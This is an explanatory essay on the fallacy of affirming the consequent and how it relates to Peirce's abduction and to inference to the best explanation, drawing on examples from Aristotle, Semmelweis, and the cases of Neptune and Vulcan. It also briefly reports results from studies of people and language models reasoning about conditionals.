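# Affirming the consequent, abduction and inference to the best explanation

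## What is wrong with affirming the consequent?

Affirming the consequent is the argument "If P then Q; Q; therefore P". In the conditional "If P then Q", P is the antecedent and Q is the consequent, so someone who argues this way affirms the consequent to conclude the antecedent. Logic textbooks list it as a formal fallacy, which is an argument that is faulty because of its form, whatever its subject.

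Much respectable reasoning seems to have the same form as affirming the consequent. A doctor sees the rash that measles would produce and suspects measles. A geologist finds the scratches that a glacier would have left and concludes that a glacier passed. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) called the step from a surprising fact to a hypothesis worth testing "abduction". The philosopher of science Peter Lipton later defended a related but more ambitious kind of reasoning, inference to the best explanation, in which people accept a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals would. Whether either kind of reasoning is fallacious depends on what exactly is wrong with affirming the consequent.

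### The form and its invalidity

Four simple arguments start from the same conditional and differ in what they add to it.

| Argument | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | If P then Q | P | Q | Yes |
| Modus tollens | If P then Q | Not Q | Not P | Yes |
| Affirming the consequent | If P then Q | Q | P | No |
| Denying the antecedent | If P then Q | Not P | Not Q | No |

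An argument is valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. One counterexample is therefore enough to show that an argument form is invalid. If a number is divisible by four, it is even; six is even; therefore six is divisible by four. Both premises are true, but the conclusion is false.

"If P then Q" rules out only the case where P is true and Q is false. Three cases remain: both are true, both are false, or Q is true and P is false. Adding the premise P leaves only the case where both are true, so Q follows, which is modus ponens. Adding "not Q" leaves only the case where both are false, so "not P" follows, which is modus tollens. Adding Q, as in affirming the consequent, leaves one case where P is true and another where it is false, so P does not follow.

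Plenty of good reasoning is invalid in this sense. An inference is ampliative when its conclusion goes beyond what its premises contain, as when someone who has met only white swans expects the next one to be white. No ampliative inference is valid, because the added content could be false even if the premises are true. Logicians call an argument "sound" only if it is valid and has true premises, so no ampliative inference is sound either. The right standard for such inferences is reliability. A rule of inference is reliable if it mostly leads from true premises to true conclusions. This depends on how the world is, so it can't be checked on paper as validity can. For example, inferring rain from wet ground is reliable in Manchester but not on a street that the council hoses down every dawn.

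### Aristotle's examples and Davies's reply

Aristotle identified the fallacy in *On Sophistical Refutations*, a fourth-century BC treatment of deceptive arguments, and gave several examples. People mistake bile for honey because both are yellow. The ground is wet after rain, so people who find it wet suppose that it has been raining. Speakers who want to show that a man is an adulterer point out that he dresses smartly and wanders about at night, though many innocent men do both. A man with a fever is hot, but a hot man does not necessarily have one.

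Aristotle uses the fever example to show what is wrong with an argument by the philosopher Melissus, who reasoned that whatever has come to be has a beginning, the universe has not come to be, and so the universe has no beginning. Strictly, this is denying the antecedent. Aristotle can group it with the fever argument because each would be valid if the converse of its conditional were true ("if Q then P" instead of "if P then Q"). He says people fall for the fallacy because they suppose "the relation of consequence is convertible", so that if Q follows from P, P must also follow from Q.

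Davies (2020), in *In Defence of a Fallacy*, finds it hard to believe that anyone thinks this way. Nobody supposes that everything yellow is honey, since everybody knows that lemons are yellow too. Nor do people hold a general theory that conditionals convert, and most would deny it if somebody explained the question to them. The honey argument therefore persuades hardly anyone. But people constantly draw inferences like those about the wet ground, the well-dressed man and the feverish patient, and could not manage without them. Davies sees water both in the street and in the courtyard, and concludes that it has rained. Street cleaners might have wetted the street and a neighbour washing his car the courtyard, but rain would explain both. When he finds nobody at the bus stop, he infers that the bus has just gone. Davies argues that if every such inference were a blunder, we would have to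 attribute "massive logical ineptitude" to everybody, and that it is more plausible that these inferences are decent abductions.

Davies is surely right about the lemons, but Aristotle's account does not require anyone to hold a belief about all yellow things. A person who sees a wet street and says it has rained may suppose only that nothing else would have wetted it here this morning. That belief is the converse restricted to one occasion. People hold such beliefs constantly, and they are often correct.

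The appeal to daily practice also proves less than it seems to. The inference from the windows is good because of the second window and what Davies knows about his street and his neighbour. Without these, "if it has rained, the ground is wet; the ground is wet" gives much less reason to think it has rained. Godden and Zenker (2015) argue in *Denying Antecedents and Affirming Consequents* that, on any of the usual accounts of what a conditional means, the support that Q gives to P depends on facts the conditional does not state, in particular how strongly P and Q are correlated. For example, given "if something is an orchid, then it is a plant", the inference "this is a plant, so it is an orchid" is reasonable at an orchid show but very weak in a forest. The form is the same in both places and the conditional is equally true, so the difference must come from how many of the plants in each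 place are orchids.

Godden and Zenker also say that such arguments, as stated, give no reason for their conclusions until the arguer spells out the missing facts and those facts are true. That seems too strict as a rule for conversation, where speakers leave most of their background knowledge unsaid and expect hearers to fill it in. But they seem right that the merit of a good instance comes from those missing facts.

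### When the pattern is harmless

Sometimes the converse of a conditional is also true. A triangle with three equal sides has three equal angles, and vice versa, so it is safe to infer equal sides from equal angles. Blochowiak, Castelain and colleagues (2022) point out in *If and only if people were logical!* that replacing "if" with "if and only if" turns affirming the consequent into an ordinary modus ponens. Everyday speech often invites this reading. Someone who offers ten dollars for washing a car normally implies that they won't pay unless the car is washed. The linguists Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky named this strengthening "conditional perfection" in 1971. A neighbour who later sees the money change hands may then infer that somebody washed the car. But this inference depends on the converse, and the neighbour needs some reason to assume it, since the money might be a birthday present.

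The pattern is also harmless when the arguer doesn't claim that the conclusion must follow. Someone who says "The ground is wet, so it has probably rained" claims only that rain is likely, so it doesn't matter that the argument is deductively invalid. The inference may still be bad if the speaker has forgotten that street cleaners also wet the ground. In that case the evidence supports the conclusion only weakly, and showing this requires some knowledge of the street.

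So a reader has to work out which claim the arguer is making. Words like "must" and "this proves" suggest that the conclusion is meant to be certain, while "probably" and "I suspect" suggest that it is meant only to be likely. Often there is no such word, and philosophers disagree about how generous to be in those cases. Michael Burke, writing about denying the antecedent in 1994, proposed that readers should find a fallacy in an argument only if the balance of evidence, in the text and around it, favours that reading. One of his cases is a speaker who says that capital punishment would be justified if it deterred murder, that it does not deter murder, and that it is therefore not justified. Burke takes the speaker to be assuming, without saying so, that capital punishment is unjustified if it does not deter murder, which makes the argument valid. He concluded that published authors commit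 the fallacy rarely, if ever.

Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2016), in *Denying the Antecedent*, accept the charitable reading of that example but reject the conclusion. Burke had searched 81 books, as well as articles on fallacies, and found nine real passages cited as instances. Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald object that he considered only passages whose grammar already resembles the textbook pattern, where the mistake would be easiest to notice and so least likely to survive. Their stricter test for a charge of fallacy requires good reason to think that the stated conditional is a premise of the argument, and good reason to think that the arguer is not relying on its converse.

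On Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald's reading, Bertrand Russell fails the test. Russell was attacking the view, which he traced to William James, that people who do not believe in God will not behave well, and he cited Henry VIII, a believer who behaved badly. Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald present this as denying the antecedent, but they note that any such argument can be recast as affirming the consequent: whoever behaves well believes in God; Henry believed in God; so Henry should have behaved well. Because he did not, Russell takes the view to be refuted. But Henry is a counterexample only to the claim that belief in God is enough for good conduct, and James never said that. Russell also could not defend the inference as merely probable, since a single counterexample refutes a claim only if the claim implies what turned out to be false.

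Godden and Zenker take a further limit on charity from the philosopher Jonathan Adler. People tend to offer rescuing interpretations only after someone has alleged a fallacy, and an extra premise doesn't improve an argument if the arguer could not have supported it. The same suspicion should apply to a "probably" added after the accusation. One practical check is to offer the arguer a rival explanation, such as that the street cleaners came by at six. Someone who meant "probably" will become less confident that it rained, while someone who meant "must" has to show that the cleaners make no difference or give up the argument.

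### How people and language models judge the form

Psychologists have tested how people judge this form for decades. Marcus and Rips (1979) showed people examples of all four arguments and asked them to judge each one valid or invalid. Floridi (2008), in *Logical fallacies as informational shortcuts*, recounts that participants often judged affirming the consequent and denying the antecedent valid, and often rejected modus tollens, which is valid. Floridi mentions two standard explanations for why people accept the invalid forms: they hear "if" as "if and only if", or they mistake what is probable for what is necessary. These are the two harmless cases again, but here they are offered as explanations of error because participants were asked about validity.

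The best figures on how often people affirm the consequent come from *A Meta-Analysis of Conditional Reasoning* (Ragni, Dames and Johnson-Laird, 2019), which pooled 39 experiments with 2,378 participants, mostly using abstract material. Among those who drew modus ponens, 42.3% drew all four inferences and 18.3% drew only the two valid ones. Adding up the reported patterns that include affirming the consequent gives about 56% overall, with about 51% when people evaluated a supplied conclusion and about 70% when they had to produce their own. These rates somewhat overstate the error, because a few of the studies used "if and only if" sentences, for which the inference is correct.

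The patterns also bear on Aristotle's diagnosis. A person who takes the conditional to run both ways should draw all four inferences, and three quarters of those who affirmed the consequent did. A person who agrees to everything would do the same, but a habit of agreeing cannot explain why half of those who had to state their own conclusions also drew all four. The remaining quarter of those who affirmed the consequent, about 14% of the whole sample, did so without denying the antecedent, which a simple two-way reading does not predict.

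It is also unclear whether people form the two-way reading when they meet the sentence. Blochowiak and colleagues describe earlier work by Bonnefond and others, who measured reading times and brain responses to conditionals about letters. Readers showed no sign of extra effort at the conditional. They slowed down at the second premise, when they saw Q instead of the P they had expected, and those who went on to accept the argument slowed as much as those who rejected it. Blochowiak and colleagues then compared abstract with realistic material and found evidence of the two-way reading only for some of the realistic sentences. Aristotle's account therefore fits the answers many people give better than what they seem to do while reading.

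Language models have been given a similar test. In *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026) tested four models on two sets of 216 problems. In the first set, the models had to say what followed from two premises, so affirming the consequent was wrong. In the second, they had to say which hypothesis, if any, would explain an observation, so affirming the consequent was often right. Without worked examples, the best model, GPT-4, scored 72.22% on deduction and 41.67% on abduction. With examples, the best scores were 95.83% on deduction (GPT-4) and 75.46% on abduction (Llama-3-70B). All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

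People get no such notice of which task they are doing. Floridi remarks that students follow the teacher in logic class and return to their old habits at the pub. The hospital is a harder case than the pub because the people with the habit there are experts. A student loses the mark for writing that people with fevers are hot, this patient is hot, and therefore this patient has a fever. But a doctor who feels the patient's forehead and reasons the same way will look for an infection, and would be negligent not to.

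## What did Peirce claim for abduction?

Peirce worked for about four decades on the kind of reasoning a doctor uses when she feels a hot forehead and suspects an infection. He first called it "hypothesis", and later "retroduction" or "abduction". Over that time he claimed less and less for its conclusion.

### The beans

In an 1878 essay, collected in *Chance, Love, and Logic* (1923), Peirce imagines entering a room that holds several bags of beans. A handful of white beans lies on the table. He finds a bag that contains only white beans and infers, "as a probability, or as a fair guess", that the handful came from it. To show what kind of inference this is, he takes a deduction made up of a rule, a case and a result, and rearranges the three lines.

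| Inference | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule: every bean in this bag is white | Case: these beans came from this bag | Result: these beans are white |
| Induction | Case: these beans came from this bag | Result: these beans are white | Rule: every bean in this bag is white |
| Hypothesis | Rule: every bean in this bag is white | Result: these beans are white | Case: these beans came from this bag |

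Only the deduction is valid. The induction could go wrong because there may be a black bean at the bottom of the bag. The hypothesis is a case of affirming the consequent. For the handful on the table, the rule means "if these beans came from this bag, they are white". The result affirms the consequent of that conditional, and the conclusion is its antecedent. Both premises could be true and the conclusion false, since the beans might have come from a shop.

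Peirce himself called hypothesis "a weak kind of argument", which often leaves us unable to say that we believe its conclusion. Yet some of his examples are strong because of facts that the three lines of the argument leave out. In a Turkish port he met a man on horseback with four riders holding a canopy over his head. He inferred that this was the governor, because he could think of nobody else who would receive such an honour. In another example, an anonymous note is written on a torn piece of paper, and a piece found in a suspect's desk has a torn edge that fits it exactly. The match is strong evidence because torn edges hardly ever match by accident.

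Peirce also tried a version with probabilities. Most of the beans in this bag are white, and this handful came from this bag, so probably most of the handful are white. If few of the handful turn out to be white, Peirce keeps the rule about the bag and concludes that the handful probably came from another bag. Peirce himself pointed out that this form of argument, which resembles modus tollens, is valid without "probably" but no longer safe with it. Anyone who buys a lottery ticket will probably not win the jackpot, but it does not follow that someone who won the jackpot probably had no ticket.

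The exercise led Peirce to point out that we adopt a hypothesis both because it would explain the facts and because the facts would probably have been different if it were false. If the suspect had not written the note, for example, the edges would almost certainly not have matched. The lottery inference meets the second condition, since someone with a ticket would probably not have won, but it fails the first because having no ticket cannot explain a win.

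Peirce later thought he had made too much of these rearrangements. Mohammadian's *Abduction* quotes his 1902 admission that he had made a "capital error" by treating the forms of the syllogism as more fundamental than they are. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), Peirce explained that the syllogism had first suggested abduction to him, but that he no longer introduced it that way because only someone who already understood syllogisms very deeply would learn much about abduction from it.

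### The schema of 1903

In another lecture of the same year, *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*, Peirce gave the form that later writers usually quote. It is easy to compare with the fallacy if we put the fallacy's premises in the same order.

| Affirming the consequent | Peirce's schema |
|---|---|
| Q | "The surprising fact, C, is observed" |
| If P then Q | "if A were true, C would be a matter of course" |
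| Therefore P | "there is reason to suspect that A is true" |

C in Peirce's schema corresponds to Q in affirming the consequent, and A corresponds to P. In a letter of 1905, which Bellucci and Pietarinen (2020) quote in *Peirce on the Justification of Abduction*, Peirce described abduction as "reasoning from consequent to antecedent". But each line of the schema differs from the corresponding line of affirming the consequent. The fact has to be surprising, A has to make it a matter of course, and the conclusion is only that there is reason to suspect that A is true.

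Surprise prompts people to look for a hypothesis. Peirce says in *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903) that we learn nothing new when things turn out as we expected, but a surprise makes us want an explanation. Requiring the fact to be surprising also rules out some bad inferences. Suppose a man takes a herbal pill for a cold and is well within a week. If the pill cured colds, his recovery would be a matter of course. But most colds clear up in about a week anyway, so his recovery is no surprise and gives him no reason to credit the pill.

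The words "a matter of course" require a real connection between A and C. Logicians often use a weaker "if", on which a conditional is true whenever its consequent is true. On that reading, "if the moon is made of cheese, the ground is wet" is true on any wet day. Peirce's wording excludes this case, because a moon made of cheese would not lead anyone to expect wet ground. His wording still allows many silly hypotheses. A promise of a million dollars would explain why a philosopher wrote a paper, as Mohammadian notes in *Beyond the Instinct-Inference Dichotomy*, but that is no reason to take the hypothesis seriously.

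An example in Woods's *Abduction and Inference to the Best Explanation* shows how little these two requirements could establish alone. Fred comes home and finds his back door wide open, which never happens. The open door would be a matter of course if Fred had forgotten to shut it that morning, if his wife had come home early, if his son had paid a surprise visit, or if burglars had broken in. If surprise and "a matter of course" were enough to show that a hypothesis is true, Fred could conclude that all four are true.

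The weaker conclusion removes this difficulty, because Fred can have reason to suspect four things when only one of them happened. It is therefore the main difference between abduction and the fallacy. Someone who follows the schema never concludes that A is true, or even that A is probable. Fred can suspect burglars while thinking it more likely that he forgot the door. This fits Peirce's general view of fallacies, since he says in the same lecture that a weak argument is still logical if it "does not pretend to a strength that it does not possess". Bellucci and Pietarinen show that elsewhere he phrased the conclusion of an abduction as a question to investigate, namely whether A is true.

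### From suspicion to test

Peirce needed a further way to get from suspicion to knowledge, and in his later work he made abduction the first of three stages of inquiry. An inquirer proposes a hypothesis by abduction, works out by deduction what else people should observe if it is true, and tests those predictions by induction.

Woods describes two cases from astronomy that began alike. In the 1840s astronomers noticed that Uranus was straying from the path predicted by Newton's laws. If an unknown planet were pulling on it, this would be a matter of course. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams separately calculated where such a planet would have to be, and astronomers at the Berlin Observatory observed Neptune. In 1859 Le Verrier reasoned in the same way about Mercury, whose orbit was shifting by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's laws allowed, and proposed a planet near the Sun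 called Vulcan. Nobody confirmed that Vulcan existed, and in 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity explained Mercury's orbit without it. Both abductions fit the schema, so Le Verrier would have been misled about Vulcan if the schema had allowed him to conclude that the planet exists.

Inferring a hypothesis from a successful prediction still affirms the consequent, as in "If the planet exists, we will see a point of light here; we see it; so the planet exists." Peirce answered this by treating testing as sampling. A hypothesis has many consequences, and investigators who find that a fair sample of them are true may infer that the rest are too, much as they might judge a bag of beans by a handful.

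The sample has to be fair, and Peirce laid down rules for this in 1878. Investigators should state the hypothesis before they make the observations that test it. They should not test only the kind of prediction they know it gets right, and they should record its failures as well as its successes. The surprising fact that prompted the hypothesis is poor evidence by this standard, because people chose the hypothesis to fit it. Peirce gives the example of Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed in 1738 that a gas consists of small particles in motion. This explained Boyle's law, by which doubling the pressure on a gas halves its volume. Peirce thought scientists were right to neglect the theory while Boyle's law was its only support. It became credible once physicists connected it with the mechanical theory of heat and with many other facts.

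### Guessing and economy

In a 1901 piece on Hume and miracles, part of which is available as *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* (2013), Peirce remarks that disproving a single hypothesis may take several able people their whole working lives, and that in physics there are sometimes infinitely many possible hypotheses. A physicist who gets a strange result in the laboratory might suspect the positions of the planets, or a magic word that the dowager empress of China spoke a year ago. Yet Peirce thought that physicists usually come close to the right hypothesis within a dozen guesses.

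He explained this by a guessing instinct. Human minds developed under the laws of nature, and ancestors who guessed very badly about mammoths and tigers died early. He claimed only that the instinct was right much more often than blind chance would be, not that it was right more often than wrong. His more desperate argument was that no other kind of reasoning produces new ideas, so people must either trust abduction or give up on learning anything they cannot directly perceive. In *A Neglected Argument* (1908) he compares science to a bridge in which abduction lays every new plank.

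In his short 1970 book on Peirce's theory, K. T. Fann objected that the guessing instinct cannot justify abduction, because it is itself a hypothesis that Peirce reached by abduction. Bellucci and Pietarinen accept that the argument is circular but deny that the circle is vicious, because Peirce went on to test the hypothesis against the history of science, where many guesses have turned out to be true. That is a real test, but the sample is doubtful. Historians of science are more likely to record a successful guess, such as the existence of Neptune, than the thousands that were quickly dropped, and Peirce's own rules require counting the failures. He also conceded in 1898 that instinct gives less and less guidance as science moves away from everyday phenomena. The instinct is therefore a better reason to trust Fred's guesses about his door than a physicist's guesses about atoms.

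Investigators with a short list of guesses still have to decide which to test first, and Peirce advised them to economise on money, time, thought and energy. If one hypothesis takes two or three days to test and another takes a month, he says in *Lowell Lecture VIII*, the quick one should go first "even if its apparent likelihood is a good deal less". The radio astronomers Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson faced such a choice in the 1960s, when their antenna picked up a faint noise from every part of the sky. Mohammadian points out that New York City was the best candidate to test first, because they only had to turn the antenna towards it. They also removed some pigeons from the antenna and considered a recent atomic test as a possible cause. The noise turned out to be radiation left over from the Big Bang.

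Peirce gave some weight to probability when choosing which hypotheses to test. If a man offered to show him how to turn lead into gold, he would reply that he had no time to make gold. His reason was that testing an improbable hypothesis was likely to waste effort. But he thought that most judgements of how probable a hypothesis is before testing were too subjective to be worth much. He also preferred hypotheses that were simple or broad in scope, because they were easier to investigate. A high place in this ranking is therefore not evidence that a hypothesis is true. Peirce wrote that abduction "commits us to nothing" and only puts a hypothesis on the list of cases to be tried.

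### Frankfurt's objections and the readings of Peirce

In 1958 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt raised two difficulties for the schema, which Igor Douven discusses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*. One concerns Peirce's claim that abduction is the only kind of reasoning that introduces new ideas. A already appears in the premise "if A were true, C would be a matter of course", so the reasoner must have thought of A before drawing the conclusion. Douglas Anderson replied that A may come to mind in the premise and the conclusion at the same moment, but Mohammadian observes that nothing in the schema prevents A from coming first. Frankfurt seems to be right, because the schema describes what to do with an idea that somebody already has. Peirce half conceded the point when he said, just after stating the schema, that nobody can conjecture A until its whole content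 is present in that premise.

Frankfurt then considered whether abduction might select hypotheses for testing. He objected that it would be a poor filter, because endlessly many hypotheses would account for any given fact. Douven replies that it may be harder for a hypothesis to make a fact "a matter of course" than to account for it. If Peirce's phrase means giving a satisfactory explanation, perhaps only a handful of hypotheses would pass. Douven leaves it to Peirce scholars to say whether Peirce meant this, and some evidence suggests he did not. In a 1901 manuscript that Bellucci and Pietarinen quote, Peirce says that a supposed state of things would explain a phenomenon if the phenomenon would be "a necessary consequence" of it, which is the undemanding standard Frankfurt had in mind. Peirce could still answer Frankfurt, but only by relying on the guessing instinct and the economy of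 research, which are not in the schema.

Scholars disagree about which of these things Peirce meant by "abduction" in his later work. Some, including Jaakko Hintikka, think he meant the generation of hypotheses. But Peirce held that inference is deliberate and self-controlled, and instinctive guessing is neither. Others, including Daniel McKaughan, think he meant the ranking of hypotheses for testing. This reading makes abduction deliberate, but it leaves out instinct and is hard to reconcile with Peirce's belief that discovering laws of nature takes someone like Galileo or Kepler. Mohammadian argues that abduction includes both, and that an inference can be partly involuntary. Even in deduction, a person who puts the premises together cannot help seeing that the conclusion follows.

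The combined reading fits Peirce's writings best, since he sometimes discusses both activities in a single paragraph. Mohammadian is willing to drop the schema if it does not fit, but it belongs naturally between the two activities, when someone has thought of A and sees that it would explain C but has not yet decided whether to spend time on it. Abduction does not show that A is true on any of these readings.

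### Acting on a suspicion

People often have to act before anyone can test a hypothesis. Woods, who developed his account of abduction with the logician Dov Gabbay, calls a successful abduction "ignorance-preserving yet action-motivating". Fred still does not know why his door is open, but he calls the police from outside and warns his wife not to go in until they have checked the house. Burglars had in fact cut through a basement window. The call would have been sensible even if Fred had thought it more likely that he had forgotten to close the door, because walking in on a burglar is much worse than making an unnecessary phone call.

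Woods also holds that a reason to suspect a hypothesis is no evidence at all that it is true. Peirce said that abduction gives no grounds for belief, but Woods's claim goes too far. At lunchtime Fred had no particular reason to suspect burglars, and all that has changed since is that he has seen the open door. If the open door were no evidence of a burglary, he would have had just as much reason to call the police on any other evening.

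## What does inference to the best explanation add?

Nothing burns in a vacuum, and eighteenth-century chemists had two explanations for this. Antoine Lavoisier held that a burning substance combines with oxygen, which a vacuum cannot supply. His opponents held that it gives off a substance called phlogiston, which needs air to absorb it. Dellsén (2024), in *Abductive Reasoning in Science*, uses the case to show how little Peirce's schema establishes. The schema gives reason to suspect that each theory is true, but the theories contradict each other, so a chemist who wants to believe one has to choose between them.

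### Harman's rule

The American philosopher Gilbert Harman described a way of choosing in a short 1965 paper, which gave inference to the best explanation its name. Cabrera, in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, quotes a later version by William Lycan that sets it out in four lines. In the terms used here, it runs:

1. E is a fact that needs explaining.
2. H would explain E.
3. No available rival would explain E as well as H would.
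4. Therefore, H is true.

Without the third line, this is very close to affirming the consequent. Harman saw that several hypotheses might explain the same evidence, and said that we must be able to reject the others before we accept one.

The second line also differs from "if H then E". A falling barometer is a good sign that a storm is coming, but it does not explain the storm. Conversely, a hypothesis can explain a fact without implying it. Smoking explains many cases of lung cancer, though plenty of smokers never get the disease. Dellsén also uses smoking to illustrate how rival hypotheses are compared. Lung cancer is more common among smokers, and the hypothesis that smoking causes it explains this much better than coincidence does. It also explains this better than the statistician R. A. Fisher's suggestion that lung cancer might cause an unconscious irritation that leads people to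 smoke.

Harman's conclusion is as strong as the fallacy's, since he infers that the hypothesis is true, not merely worth suspecting. In some later versions, the conclusion is that it is probably true. Either conclusion depends on the hypothesis being a better explanation than its rivals. Harman said little about what makes a hypothesis better, beyond mentioning that it might be simpler, more plausible or less ad hoc, or might explain more.

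### The relation to Peirce's abduction

Harman wrote that inference to the best explanation "corresponds approximately" to abduction, and Lipton also treated the two as nearly the same. Mohammadian argues that they overlap but differ in two main ways. First, Peirce included the invention of hypotheses, which he credited to a guessing instinct, while Lipton mostly explains how people narrow down the possibilities. Mohammadian connects this change with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who in 1938 separated how scientists come up with theories from how they justify them. Reichenbach left the study of how they come up with theories to psychology, and complained that Peirce's remarks on abduction confused the two.

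The other difference is when to rank the hypotheses. Peirce ranked them before testing and expected enough testing to leave only the true one. Lipton expected several to survive the tests, so he ranked the survivors to decide which to believe.

Peirce and Lipton both valued simplicity, but Peirce valued it because it makes hypotheses easier to test, while Lipton took it as a sign that a hypothesis is true. Lipton's view needs a further defence because it is a claim about the world, whereas Peirce was giving advice on saving effort.

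### Lipton's account and childbed fever

Lipton set out his account in a 1991 book, which he revised in 2004. His main example is Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor at the Vienna General Hospital in the 1840s. The hospital had two maternity divisions, and childbed fever killed far more mothers in the first. In 1846 it killed about 11% of mothers there and under 3% in the second.

Nobody can compare every possible explanation, so people start from a short list. Lipton thought that background beliefs and contrasts keep it short. Semmelweis's background beliefs gave him no reason to consider astrology. He was asking why more women died in one division than in the other, and this contrast narrowed the list further. An epidemic or a bad diet might cause a fever, but both divisions shared these, so neither could explain the difference.

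Inquirers then look for new data to eliminate some of the candidates. Women in the first division gave birth in a different position from women in the second. Semmelweis changed the position in the first division, but the death rate stayed the same. He also noticed that medical students in the first division were delivering babies after performing autopsies. He suspected that matter from the corpses was causing the fever, so in May 1847 he ordered the students to wash their hands in chlorinated lime. According to the textbook *Inferring and Explaining*, the death rates in 1848 were 1.2% in the first division and 1.3% in the second.

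If more than one candidate survives, Lipton compares their explanatory virtues, such as simplicity, scope, precision, a known mechanism and fit with background belief. He calls the winner the "loveliest" explanation, meaning the one that would provide the most understanding if it were true. It may not be the "likeliest" explanation, the one that is most probably true. A conspiracy theory, for example, might make sense of a great many events if it were true, but still be unlikely. It is very likely that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power, but this explains almost nothing.

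Lipton needed the distinction because a rule of inferring the likeliest explanation would be trivial. People following it would believe whatever is most probably true, but the rule wouldn't help them find out what that is. He therefore proposed that people use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. It's not clear how good a guide it is. Douven, in the Stanford Encyclopedia's main entry on abduction, cites experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which people sometimes greatly overrated the probability of simpler explanations. Scientists, however, don't always prefer simplicity. The physicist Paul Dirac, for example, thought it would be surprising if magnetic monopoles, particles with a single magnetic pole, did not exist, given that quantum mechanics allows them. Dellsén concludes that whether simplicity is a sign of truth depends on the subject and on what people already know about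 it.

The childbed fever case does little to settle this, because Semmelweis had his answer before he needed to compare explanatory virtues. Bird, in *Eliminative Abduction*, argues that the case illustrates eliminating rivals better than it illustrates choosing the loveliest explanation. John Norton (2021), in *The Material Theory of Induction*, sees it as an example of John Stuart Mill's method of difference: if an effect occurs in only one of two situations, and they differ in a single respect, that respect is the cause. Semmelweis himself argued this way, stressing that nothing else in the first division had changed when the deaths fell.

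The history is also less tidy than Lipton's version. Dana Tulodziecki (2013), in *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis*, argues that Semmelweis was not the excellent reasoner philosophers have taken him to be. Mohammadian finds her case convincing and notes that at some stages Semmelweis ignored available alternative explanations. Philosophers had puzzled over why other doctors rejected his argument, and Tulodziecki answers that it was not as good as philosophers thought. The fall in deaths is still strong evidence about the effect of hand-washing, but the case gives little support to the claim that scientists make discoveries by following Lipton's steps.

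### Musgrave's valid version

Most defenders of inference to the best explanation accept that it is invalid. Davey (2024), in *There are No Bad Lots*, remarks that this need not worry anyone, because the rule is not meant to be deductive. It did worry the philosopher Alan Musgrave. As Psillos (2003), in *Thinking About the Ultimate Argument for Realism*, explains, Musgrave was a deductivist who thought the usual form fallacious and tried to repair it by making it valid. His version is roughly this:

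1. It is reasonable to accept a satisfactory explanation of a fact as true, if it is also the best available explanation.
2. E is a fact.
3. H explains E satisfactorily.
4. No available rival explains E better.
5. Therefore, it is reasonable to accept H as true.

Musgrave's argument is valid, but anyone could make affirming the consequent valid in the same way, by adding the premise that it is reasonable to accept P whenever "if P then Q" and Q are both true. That premise is absurd, since it would make it reasonable to accept that every plant is an orchid. Musgrave's first premise is much more plausible, but the whole dispute is now about whether to accept it.

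Musgrave defended inference to the best explanation by distinguishing reasons for believing something from reasons that show it is true. If people have looked hard for faults in a hypothesis and found none, it may be reasonable for them to believe it for the time being, even if it is false. This seems right about what we can fairly expect of people, but it doesn't show how often they will be correct.

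Betz (2011), in *Justifying Inference to the Best Explanation as a Practical Meta-Syllogism*, defends a similar principle by appeal to the aim of robustness. He argues that accepting the best explanation makes a person's position more likely to stay coherent whatever the answers to a wide range of other questions. His argument also needs the premise that we should accept one of the available explanations. A sceptic can reject that premise and accept none of them.

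### The best of a bad lot

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave the best-known reason for caution about this inference. He wrote in 1989 that people can compare only the hypotheses somebody has thought of, so the winner may be "the best of a bad lot". Harman's phrase "any other hypothesis" could mean every possible hypothesis or only the available ones. In the first case nobody can know that the premise is true, and in the second the premise may be true even though the right explanation is not among the hypotheses compared.

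Inference to the best explanation succeeded with Neptune and failed with Vulcan. An unseen planet was a better explanation of Uranus's path than a failure of Newton's long-successful theory, and it was true. The discovery of Neptune made an unseen planet seem an even better explanation of Mercury's path in 1859, but the correct explanation was a new theory of gravity that nobody would conceive for more than fifty years.

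The list of candidates grew in the meantime but did not improve. Norton describes a survey of them that the astronomer Erwin Freundlich published in June 1915. It covered unseen planets, a flattened Sun, a cloud of matter around the Sun, and a change to Newton's law that made gravity weaken with distance very slightly faster than the inverse square. All four conflicted with other observations. Einstein did not explain Mercury's orbit until that November, so anyone who had accepted the best of Freundlich's four explanations that summer would have accepted a false one.

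One response is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", so that one item on the list must be true. But the catch-all makes no definite predictions, so it hardly counts as an explanation. In 1859 it was the correct answer about Mercury, yet it would have come last in any ranking by explanatory virtues because it could not account for the 43 arcseconds.

Musgrave and Lipton both required the best explanation to be good enough as well as better than its rivals. This requirement would have helped in the summer of 1915, when every candidate had serious problems, but not in 1859, when Vulcan was as simple and precise an explanation as Neptune had been and worked by the same familiar mechanism. Dellsén points out more generally that scientists who accepted theories we now reject must have thought them good enough. He proposes instead that a hypothesis becomes acceptable gradually, as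 evidence for it accumulates and repeated attempts to find a better explanation fail. Evidence soon accumulated for Neptune but never for Vulcan. The proposal is an improvement, though it means that people often have to wait before they infer anything.

Theo Kuipers weakens the conclusion instead. If H explains the evidence better than its available rivals, he infers only that H is nearer the truth than they are. This fits Semmelweis's case. Bacteria cause childbed fever, so "matter from corpses" was not quite right, but it was much nearer the truth than diet or delivery position. The weaker conclusion can still be wrong. By the 1890s the available rivals to Vulcan included the small change to Newton's law, which was arguably nearer to Einstein's answer than an extra planet was. Dellsén also objects that a comparison is often not enough to act on. Governments that make climate policy need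 to know that human activity is warming the planet, not just that this hypothesis is nearer the truth than its rivals.

A different weakening helps when the leading hypotheses are closely matched, and Dellsén suggests inferring only what they have in common. His example is the origin of life. The best explanation is arguably that life began with self-replicating RNA, but some plausible rivals begin with other nucleic acids, so inferring RNA would be rash. On his approach, we would infer only that life began with some nucleic acid.

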